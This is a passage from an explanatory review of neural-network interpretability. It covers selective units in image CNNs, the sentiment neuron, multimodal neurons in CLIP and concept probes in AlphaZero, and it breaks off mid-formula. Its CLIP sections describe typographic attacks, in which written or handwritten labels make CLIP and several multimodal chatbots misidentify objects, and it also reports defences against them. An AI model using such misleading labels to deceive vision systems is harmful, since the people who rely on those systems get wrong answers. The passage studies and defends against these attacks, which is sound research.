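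In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. In bedrooms, windows were hard to remove too. Bau and colleagues suggested that objects are hard to remove when the training photographs almost always contain them.

Forcing 20 door units on produced a door in a plausible place on a building, with a matching size and style, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about the surroundings. These experiments show that the units help cause trees and doors to appear. But removing the 20 best-matching units left nearly half the tree pixels in place, so other units must contribute too.

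### What counts as a detector

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, thought that the answer was no. They recorded the hidden units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet while it processed 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly, including 1,241 of monarch butterflies. One unit looked like an excellent butterfly detector on some measures and a very poor one on others:

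| Measure | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Share of its 60 strongest pictures that show monarchs (precision) | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues defined it | 0.92 |
| Share of all monarch pictures that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of pictures above the best threshold that do not show monarchs | about 0.99 |

Informedness is the share of butterfly pictures that score above a threshold plus the share of other pictures that score below it, minus 1. Maximum informedness is the value at the best threshold. The unit did not respond to 72 of the butterfly pictures. The best result for any unit on a stricter measure was also low, with a different monarch unit ranking only 8% of the monarch pictures above every picture of anything else.

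Precision over 60 pictures can therefore be very misleading, because it ignores the butterflies that the unit misses. The class selectivity score is flawed too, because a unit that responds to one butterfly picture and nothing else gets a perfect 1. But the figure of 99% false alarms depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. In this collection, a unit that responded to 95% of monarchs and only 5% of other pictures would respond to about 1,180 monarchs and 36,000 other pictures, so 97% of its responses would still be false alarms.

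The two sides also disagree less in their measurements than in their conclusions. In the scene-trained VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found a unit that responded to aeroplanes, though the training labels included only related scenes such as airfields and runways. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on, the unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the two shares that informedness adds together, so the butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%. By this measure, the butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues rejected, is better than the aeroplane unit, which Bau and colleagues presented as a success. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so most of the photographs that activate the aeroplane unit above its threshold probably show something else.

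Monarch butterflies are one of ImageNet's training classes, so the butterfly unit is weak evidence about unplanned concepts. Gale and colleagues also tested units in scene networks that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version of the paper on the scoring method, had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 were labelled as buses. One VGG-16 unit had an average activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else, yet 47 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were not labelled as buses. On that measure, it was the best of the scene-network units they tested. Some of the 47 may have had a bus in the background, because ImageNet labels only one object per photograph, but the unit also responded at least weakly to about half of all the other pictures.

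Gale and colleagues accepted that how selective a detector must be is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they considered reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should respond to most pictures of the object and give more correct responses than false alarms. Their butterfly unit fails this standard at both of the thresholds they reported, so they are right if an observer should be able to tell from a detector's response that the object is there. Bau, Zhou and their colleagues are right if "detector" means a unit that responds much more strongly to the object than to most other things, and that the network uses as evidence. "Object-selective unit" would have been a more accurate name. A classifier can work well with such units because the next layer can combine many weak pieces of evidence, and the scene network of 2014 had 15 units for buildings alone.

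Gale and colleagues also noted that other researchers had reported highly selective units in recurrent networks trained on text, and planned to apply the same measures to those units.

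## The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a text network tracks whether a product review is favourable. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in 2017, in a network they had trained only to predict the next character. Two years earlier, a Stanford group had found simpler selective units in networks trained on the same task.

### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained some networks on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux operating system. Many were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, in which every hidden unit has a memory cell. With each new character, the cell's value $c$ changes according to

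$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, a number between −1 and 1. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much of the new content it adds. The network computes all three from the current character and its previous activations. While $f$ is 1 and $i$ is 0, the cell's value does not change.

A person could easily choose weights that switch a cell on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one. Karpathy and colleagues found that gradient descent also produced such a cell when they trained a network on real text. Other cells were active inside code comments or the brackets after an "if", and another became more active as the code's indentation deepened. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character, which would help the network predict the line break.

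Training passed the error back through only 100 characters at a time, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

Colouring text according to each cell's activation showed what the cell tracks, but did not establish that the networks' predictions depend on it. There is some indirect evidence that they do. The networks predicted better than a table-based model that used the previous 20 characters, and their advantage was clearest on characters that depend on more distant text.

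### Why the network read reviews

Unlike quotations and line breaks, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) is not marked by any single character. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted a network to learn a representation that contained sentiment without training on sentiment labels. Earlier networks that learned from unlabelled novels had done poorly at classifying reviews. Radford and colleagues suspected that those networks were too small and that novels were the wrong kind of text, so they chose product reviews as training text.

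The training text was 82 million Amazon reviews, or 38 billion bytes. A byte is a single character in most English text. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, an LSTM variant that had learned faster in early trials, with one hidden layer of 4,096 units. Training made one pass through the reviews and took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the network's prediction loss was 1.12 bits per byte, meaning it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46%.

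The training objective scored only the prediction of the next byte, but information about the reviewer's opinion can improve that prediction. Suppose that after "The battery is" the next word is "great" or "terrible", each half the time. The average loss for predicting the word is then one bit. If the earlier text of the review makes one of the two 90% likely, the average loss falls to 0.47 bits. Few positions in a review allow such a large reduction, but 38 billion bytes of training text contain many of them.

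It is therefore unsurprising that the network encoded sentiment somewhere, though Radford and colleagues had not been sure that predicting bytes would be enough. They had not planned for a single unit to encode so much of the sentiment.

### How a penalty exposed the unit

To test the representation, the researchers ran each labelled review through the network and recorded the final values of the 4,096 memory cells, squashed to between −1 and 1. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of these numbers. For this step they used an L1 penalty, which makes the classifier minimise

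$$\text{classification error} + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on unit $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that unit A is at 1 after a positive review and −1 after a negative one, while unit B is at 0.8 and −0.8. The classifier needs a total of 2 to be confident that a review is positive. It can reach this total in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of sizes (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
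|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.44 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the classifier uses unit A alone. The L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is lower when the classifier spreads the weight across both units. With thousands of units, an L1 penalty typically sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

*Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's blog post announcing the result, describes how the researchers noticed that their classifier used surprisingly few units, then looked closer and found one that predicted sentiment very well by itself. The network had formed this unit without labels, although the researchers used labels to find it.

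In the example, unit B ends up with a weight of zero even though it separates the reviews perfectly. An L1 penalty can therefore pick out the strongest unit, but it does not show that the other units contain little about sentiment.

### How well one unit predicts sentiment

Radford and colleagues classified IMDB film reviews as positive if the unit's final value was above a fitted threshold. This was 92.30% accurate. A classifier that used all 4,096 units was only slightly better, at 92.88%. The single unit also beat a strong classifier based on words and short phrases, which reached 91.87%, but the best published system reached 94.09%.

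The result that attracted the most attention was on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, while the previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. It needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that earlier system, which had trained on 6,920. The classifier could use all the units, so the record reflects the whole representation.

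The representation was much less useful on text unlike product reviews. It did not match the best systems at separating subjective sentences from objective ones, and it did poorly at judging how closely two image captions are related in meaning. Even on Yelp's reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using ten thousand times as many examples added little more than one percentage point, and with the full dataset the classifier reached 95.22%. A linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common words and phrases did slightly better, at 95.64%.

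Radford and colleagues gave several possible reasons for this plateau. Amazon reviews contain little about hospitality or location, which matter for a restaurant, and a linear classifier on fixed features can improve only so far. They also thought the final values of the cells mostly reflected the last few sentences of a long review.

The unit's activation over the course of a review fits that last explanation. It changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence complaining that nearly everything "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit seems to track the sentiment of the current passage more than a verdict on the whole review.

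### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

A network that predicts the next character can also generate text by sampling a character from its predicted probabilities, taking that character as its next input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1.

Radford and colleagues published five random samples for each setting. The samples with the unit at 1 included praise for a hammock and some well-fitting trousers, while those with the unit at −1 included complaints about a blank package and wasted money. The control was imperfect. One review from the negative setting opened with "Great little item", followed by a complaint about how hard it was to attach to a crib, and another began by calling the product great. They suggested that this might reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star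 reviews as one-star reviews.

The test shows that the unit influences what the network writes, but ten samples are too few to estimate reliably how often the override works, and the researchers did not report a success rate. They also did not report how much worse the network predicts reviews when the unit is switched off, so it is unclear how much the network normally depends on the unit.

### A surprise, and a general claim

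In the blog post, the researchers wrote, "We were very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature", but they believed the phenomenon was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step in their input. They concluded that training large predictors on large amounts of data might be a good way to learn useful representations. OpenAI later pursued this approach with GPT.

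Radford and colleagues could not explain why sentiment was so concentrated. One of their suggestions was that the LSTM's gates favor concentration. Each cell has its own gates, so preserving a value held in one cell depends only on that cell's gates, while preserving a value spread across many cells depends on all of their gates. The researchers did not test this, for example by training a network without such gates on the same reviews.

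A similar unit appeared in a second training run. For a version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference, the researchers trained another network with nearly the same settings, and its best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB. Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA used 128 processors to cut the training time for a network of the same size from a month to four hours, with similar accuracy (*Large Scale Language Modeling*, 2018). Their larger network, with 8,192 units, reached 93.8% on the Stanford sentences.

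Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, also retrained the network and found a strong sentiment unit. In their network and in NVIDIA's, the unit had the opposite sign, so high values meant a negative review. This matters little, because a network can compensate by flipping the signs of the unit's outgoing weights. But all these networks were multiplicative LSTMs trained on Amazon reviews, so the repetitions provide little evidence about whether other large predictors develop something similar.

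### What the other 4,095 units contain

Radford and colleagues took the gain of only 0.58 points on IMDB to mean that the single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. This does not follow, because adding the other units would also bring little improvement if they held much the same information, as unit B did in the example.

Radford and colleagues had released their trained network, so Donnelly and Roegiest could check. They trained classifiers with all the units, with every unit except the sentiment unit, and with the sentiment unit alone. The percentages correct were:

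| Units given to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 random units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit alone, which would not have set a record on those sentences. So the other units contain plenty of information about sentiment, and on short texts a classifier does noticeably better with them.

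These results do not show that the network doesn't need the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input, so it was still active while the network read the text. In a recurrent network, every unit can affect the others at the next step, so the remaining units may hold sentiment information partly because they received it from the sentiment unit. Testing this would require switching the unit off while the network reads.

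Donnelly and Roegiest also found that one extra word could mislead a classifier that used the units' final values. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence reduced accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging each unit's values over the whole text largely solved the problem, raising accuracy on the Stanford sentences with the extra word to 89.13%. The weakness therefore comes mostly from using only the final values, and the good results on ordinary reviews depend partly on the reviews not ending with a word that contradicts the rest.

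### Adding up words along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) investigated how recurrent networks arrive at an estimate of sentiment. They had trained the networks directly on sentiment labels, so a representation of sentiment was expected, but the mechanism was surprisingly simple.

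They treated the activations of all the hidden units as one point in a space with a dimension for each unit. For a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of this point's movement. They found that the places where the point would stay almost still if no further words arrived lay close to a single line, called a line attractor. A word such as "amazing" pushed the point towards one end and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The network's answer depended on where along the line the point finished.

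For this to work, early words must still count at the end. If each new word multiplies the effect of an earlier one by $\lambda$, the effect fades with a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln\lambda|}$$

words. Along the line, $\tau$ was about 1,000. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, over which a push along the line keeps 84% of its size. In the next slowest directions $\tau$ was about 100, which leaves only 17%.

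Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks were mostly counting positive and negative words. In support of this, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM, and did better than the LSTM on IMDB. But counting cannot handle phrases like "not bad", and they had not found how the networks processed them. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) took up this problem with an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, and it also had short-lived patterns of activity that corresponded to the two modifiers.

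The network trained on Amazon reviews may work in a similar way, since its sentiment unit's value also changes at strongly positive or negative words. But counting such words would not explain the unit's large changes at the ends of sentences, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not examine that network.

### Sentiment in large language models

Language models that learn from general text are a better test of OpenAI's claim, because nobody chose their training text for its opinions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Pythia, a family of openly available models. These models compute a separate vector of activations for every word and punctuation mark, and later vectors can include information from earlier ones.

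Tigges and colleagues used 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives to find a direction that separated the two groups. Five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2, each spread over many units. The direction also captured how context changes a word's tone. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" was negative in the early layers and became positive later, once the model had combined it with "never".

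They then removed the direction from Pythia's activations as it classified Stanford sentences that it had previously got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. This kind of ablation, which was missing from the 2017 study, shows that the model uses the direction for this task, though the remaining accuracy suggests that it also uses something else.

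Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the drop from removing it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must be using it to store a summary of the preceding words. The sentiment unit's jumps at the ends of phrases may have served a similar purpose.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked how much of sentiment a single direction fails to capture. They used GPT-4o to describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in eight styles, such as formal, casual or child-friendly. They then measured the difference between the activations for the good and bad versions in three newer models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

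When averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction in every style, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But for an individual pair of texts, removing the shared direction left 83% to 91% of the difference's length. Some of that remainder must come from the different words in the two texts, so its size does not measure how much sentiment the direction misses. Part of the remainder did vary systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the part linked to a particular tone to Llama's activations, blind judges chose the result as the better match for that tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

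These studies support a weaker form of OpenAI's claim. Models that learn to predict general text do develop a compact representation of sentiment, and at least some of them use it. But this representation is a direction spread across many units, and positive and negative versions of a text differ in much more than their position along it.

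## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a system that learned from pictures and their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the half of CLIP that processes pictures. They found units, which they called multimodal neurons, that respond to the same idea in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider".

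### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which turn a picture and a caption into vectors of the same length. According to Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, OpenAI used 400 million captioned images from the internet, and CLIP learned to pick the right caption for a picture out of 32,768. If picture $i$ has the vector $u_i$ and caption $j$ has the vector $v_j$, the probability that CLIP gives to the pair is

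$$P(j\mid i) = \frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau}},$$

where $k$ runs over all the captions on offer and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Training raises this probability for the true caption, and does the same in reverse for the true picture of each caption. The finished system can then sort pictures into new categories without further training. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goose", and takes the one closest to the picture.

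Reading helps with this objective, although it isn't an explicit part of it and the image network receives only pixels. If two of the pictures show similar cafés and each caption names its café, the sign over the door may be the only clue to which caption belongs to which picture. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. The ability extended a little beyond English, although OpenAI had filtered the training text to English. One unit responded to pictures of the words "Thank you", "Merci" and "Danke". Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

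"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" says the abstract units make sense in retrospect. A text network tends to learn broad topics, so an image network that has to match it needs visual counterparts of those topics. The exact training objective may not matter much, since an earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict captions word by word, had similar units.

### How the researchers examined the units

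Goh and colleagues mainly studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in RN50x4, a medium-sized CLIP model. This layer has about 2,560 units. For each unit, they looked at dataset examples and synthetic images. They also fed the network pictures of English words to see which words activated the unit most. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the remaining 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

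Ordinary feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it activates a unit strongly, works badly for a unit that responds to faces, logos and words alike. It tends to merge them into nonsense or to show only one. The researchers therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme:

1. They collected pictures of the theme, such as faces, and trained a linear probe on a lower layer to distinguish them from ordinary pictures.
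2. They then optimised an image $x$ to maximise

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the lower layer, $f$ is the rest of the calculation up to the unit, $w$ is the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. The product $g\odot\nabla f$ estimates how much each lower activation contributes to the unit's activation. The second term therefore rewards face-like activations only to the extent that they also help activate the unit.

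The researchers chose the theme of each faceted image, so a face in the face version is weak evidence that the unit responds to faces. The face's identity or expression is stronger evidence of what the unit responds to.

The Spider-Man unit does not depend on this method. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". The researchers compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier with the curve detectors. That detector responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

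### People, regions and emotions

The researchers sorted the units into families, including units for particular people, parts of the world, emotions, religions, brands and art styles. They looked most closely at the unit for Donald Trump, the only person with a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 pictures that activated the unit to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of those that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. This measures only the unit's precision, as Goh and colleagues acknowledged. They also tested the unit on photographs of several public figures giving speeches. It responded most to Trump and more weakly to colleagues such as Mike Pence, and its activation was below zero for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

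"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" estimates that about 4% of the units represent geographic regions. Many of these respond to place names, architecture, clothing and faces, and also to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. One unit for East Africa responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium-strength activations, which are far more common, mostly follow the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

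CLIP has units for dozens of emotions, and combinations of them cover many more. Goh and colleagues calculated which image units would best match a sentence such as "I feel bored". "Bored" was roughly a "relaxed" unit plus a "grumpy" unit, and "surprised" was a "celebration" unit plus a "shock" unit. They removed some units by hand, but they also checked for a causal effect by feeding CLIP a blank picture and artificially raising the activation of the strongest unit in each combination. This improved the match with the emotion word.

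### The comparison with human cells

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described single brain cells in epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other names. Some units in CLIP behave much the same way. Goh and colleagues found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, who also featured in the 2005 study, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

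OpenAI suggested in its blog post on the findings that abstraction might be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision. The only evidence is that CLIP's units and the patients' cells respond in similar ways. CLIP's training directly rewards linking a face to a name, since captions contain names, whereas the patients learned in ordinary life. Quiroga also connected the cells with memory, but CLIP's image network keeps nothing from one picture to the next. The units also do not fit the idea of a "grandmother neuron", because they respond to associated people and things as well, and most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own.

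### When a label overrides the object

Because the same unit responds to an object and to its name, Radford suggested testing whether a written word could change how CLIP classifies a picture. Goh and colleagues wrote a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, altering about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They then classified the pictures with a linear classifier on top of CLIP. The text often determined the result:

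| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Pictures given that answer |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

They called this a typographic attack. It also works with pen and paper, by sticking a handwritten label on an object.

CLIP had classified 74.2% of these pictures correctly before the researchers added text. Few ImageNet pictures carry a false label, so that score didn't reveal the weakness, but examining the units gave a hint of it. A unit for waste containers also responded to the word "trash", and one for piggy banks responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The researchers found other attacks, including "shark", by trying ImageNet class names one after another, but that search could not have found "trash" or "meow", which are not class names. Ilya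 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that neural networks might have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing".

Goh and colleagues compared the attack with the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" when it is printed in blue. CLIP can't slow down, so the conflict causes errors instead. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, measured the effect with ten colour words in ten inks. When word and ink conflicted, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of pictures but the ink in only about 20%, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP-2, a newer network of the same type, identified the ink in 5% to 6%. When the researchers scrambled the letters, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. The image network therefore encodes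 the ink colour, but a readable colour word usually outweighs it.

### Associations with groups of people

OpenAI also found prejudiced associations in single units. It reported a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It compared the last unit with earlier photo-tagging failures in other systems.

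Goh and colleagues found further evidence by using CLIP's image network to produce word vectors. For each word, they fed the network a picture of the word and subtracted the average activations for 10,000 words. Some analogies worked on these vectors when they masked units that respond to spelling, including the one from "king" to "queen". The vector for "terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", its highest with any word that did not contain "terror". The combinations of units for emotions had similar problems. "Pressured" used a unit for Asian culture, and "confident" used a unit for overweight people.

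CLIP may use other units to distinguish two things that trigger the same unit, so a shared unit does not prove that CLIP confuses them. A unit for a sensitive topic does not always indicate prejudice, either. Goh and colleagues noted that their "toxic" unit, which responds to hate speech, might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that argues against it. They treated such units as a warning sign and a guide to which biases to test for. That approach seems right, especially for groups that a standard bias test might leave out.

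### The missing San Francisco unit

OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood. But they could not find a San Francisco unit, and the city did not seem to break down into units for simpler ideas, such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP encodes the city as a direction across many units or in some more complicated form.

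This anecdote rests on personal photographs and a failed search, so it does not prove that no such unit exists. But it shows that a catalogue of units can omit things the network is able to recognise. Someone relying on the catalogue alone would have wrongly concluded that CLIP could not identify San Francisco.

### Smaller parts than units

Later studies have divided CLIP's representation in other ways, mostly using versions whose image network is a transformer. This network cuts the picture into patches and uses parts called attention heads to move information between the patches. A vector called the class token collects information about the whole picture. Because the heads' outputs add up, researchers can study each head separately. In 2024 Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt searched for the text descriptions that best accounted for each head's output. *From Weights to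 Concepts* (2026) describes a way to find a head's concepts from its weights alone, without any pictures.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examined the same type of network as Goh's team, which has attention heads only at the end. It split each unit's contribution according to the head that passes it on. These unit-head pairs often represent a narrower concept than the unit alone. For example, a pair may represent butterflies on clothing when its unit responds to butterflies in general.

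In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the heads to separate reading from object recognition. They broke each head's output into simpler features and collected the pictures that activated each feature. For some heads these pictures looked alike, for example all showing Siamese cats, while for others they shared only similar lettering. They then redirected the attention of the most text-dependent heads away from the patches and towards the class token. Across five versions of CLIP, this improved the classification of mislabelled objects by up to 46.9% and worsened it on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%. So the weakness depends heavily on a limited set of heads, though many heads fell between the two extremes.

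Multimodal units can also appear in a network that was not trained on pictures and captions together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Its picture input came from an image network that had never learned from text, and only a single linear layer between the two was trained on captions. Some units in GPT-J responded to particular objects in a picture, such as horses, and made related words more likely. Switching off the 6,400 units that contributed most to a word in the caption reduced that word's probability by 80% on average, while switching off as many random units in the same layers made little difference. Because the test switched off thousands of units at once, it does not show how much any single unit matters.

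### Do current models still confuse label and object?

Many chatbots that accept pictures have an image network like CLIP's connected to a language model, so they may inherit the weakness. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested this with 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A model had to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in each photograph. The percentages correct included:

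| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large transformer version | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion weights | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both CLIP models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so they chose the written word more often than the object. OpenAI's early models were unusually vulnerable. Across 99 CLIP-type networks, the average loss was 26 points, and it depended on the training data but not noticeably on size. Both LLaVA models use the large CLIP network in the second row, so the bigger model's better score suggests that a stronger language model can partly compensate. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports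 that suppressing the text-dependent parts of the image network also improved several recent models' answers about pictures with misleading text.

Newer models can still fail badly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it and asked them to name the animal. Six, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. Grok 4 Fast did so in 38 of 50 trials in English and in all 50 in Chinese. The test used a single, sparse drawing, and the researchers prevented the models from reasoning before they answered. The written word was also a plausible answer to the question, unlike the unrelated words on the sticky notes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often these models would mislabel an ordinary photograph,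 but it shows that the confusion had not disappeared five years after the first typographic attacks.

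## Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

CLIP and the sentiment network learned from text and photographs made by people, so their human concepts are perhaps less surprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a harder test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its network for concepts that human players use.

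### Learning from self-play

DeepMind developed AlphaZero after its Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy. The network's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids describing the current position and the seven before it. For each position, twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. Other grids record such things as castling rights. Nothing in the input indicates that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that an exposed king is in danger.

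The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, and each block adds its result to its input. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The network has two final outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each move and a value that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search explores possible continuations and applies the network to the positions it reaches. It spends more visits on moves to which the policy gives a high probability and on moves that lead to positions with good values. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

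The first self-play games are practically random, because the network starts with random weights. Each position then provides two training targets, the result of the game and the share of the search's visits that each move received. If $p_m$ is the policy's probability for move $m$ and $\pi_m$ is that move's share of the visits, the policy part of the objective is to make

$$-\sum_m \pi_m \log p_m$$

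as small as possible. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search likes what follows and spends 480 of its 800 visits there. Training then pushes the 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it produces better targets in turn. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, and self-play switched to the newest version every 1,000 steps. No term in the objective rewarded human-like play.

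### A probe for every layer and stage of training

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. One simple concept equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and took 93 more from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its method of evaluating positions by hand. Stockfish's functions score things like king safety, mobility (how many squares the pieces attack) and material (the total value of the pieces).

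For each concept $c$, they trained a linear probe to predict $c$ from the activations $z$ of one layer:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\big).$$

The last term is the L1 penalty that exposed the sentiment neuron, and here too it sets most weights to zero. Probes for yes-or-no concepts also squashed the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers typically trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones. For numerical concepts the score was

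$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (c_n-\hat c_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n-\bar c)^2},$$

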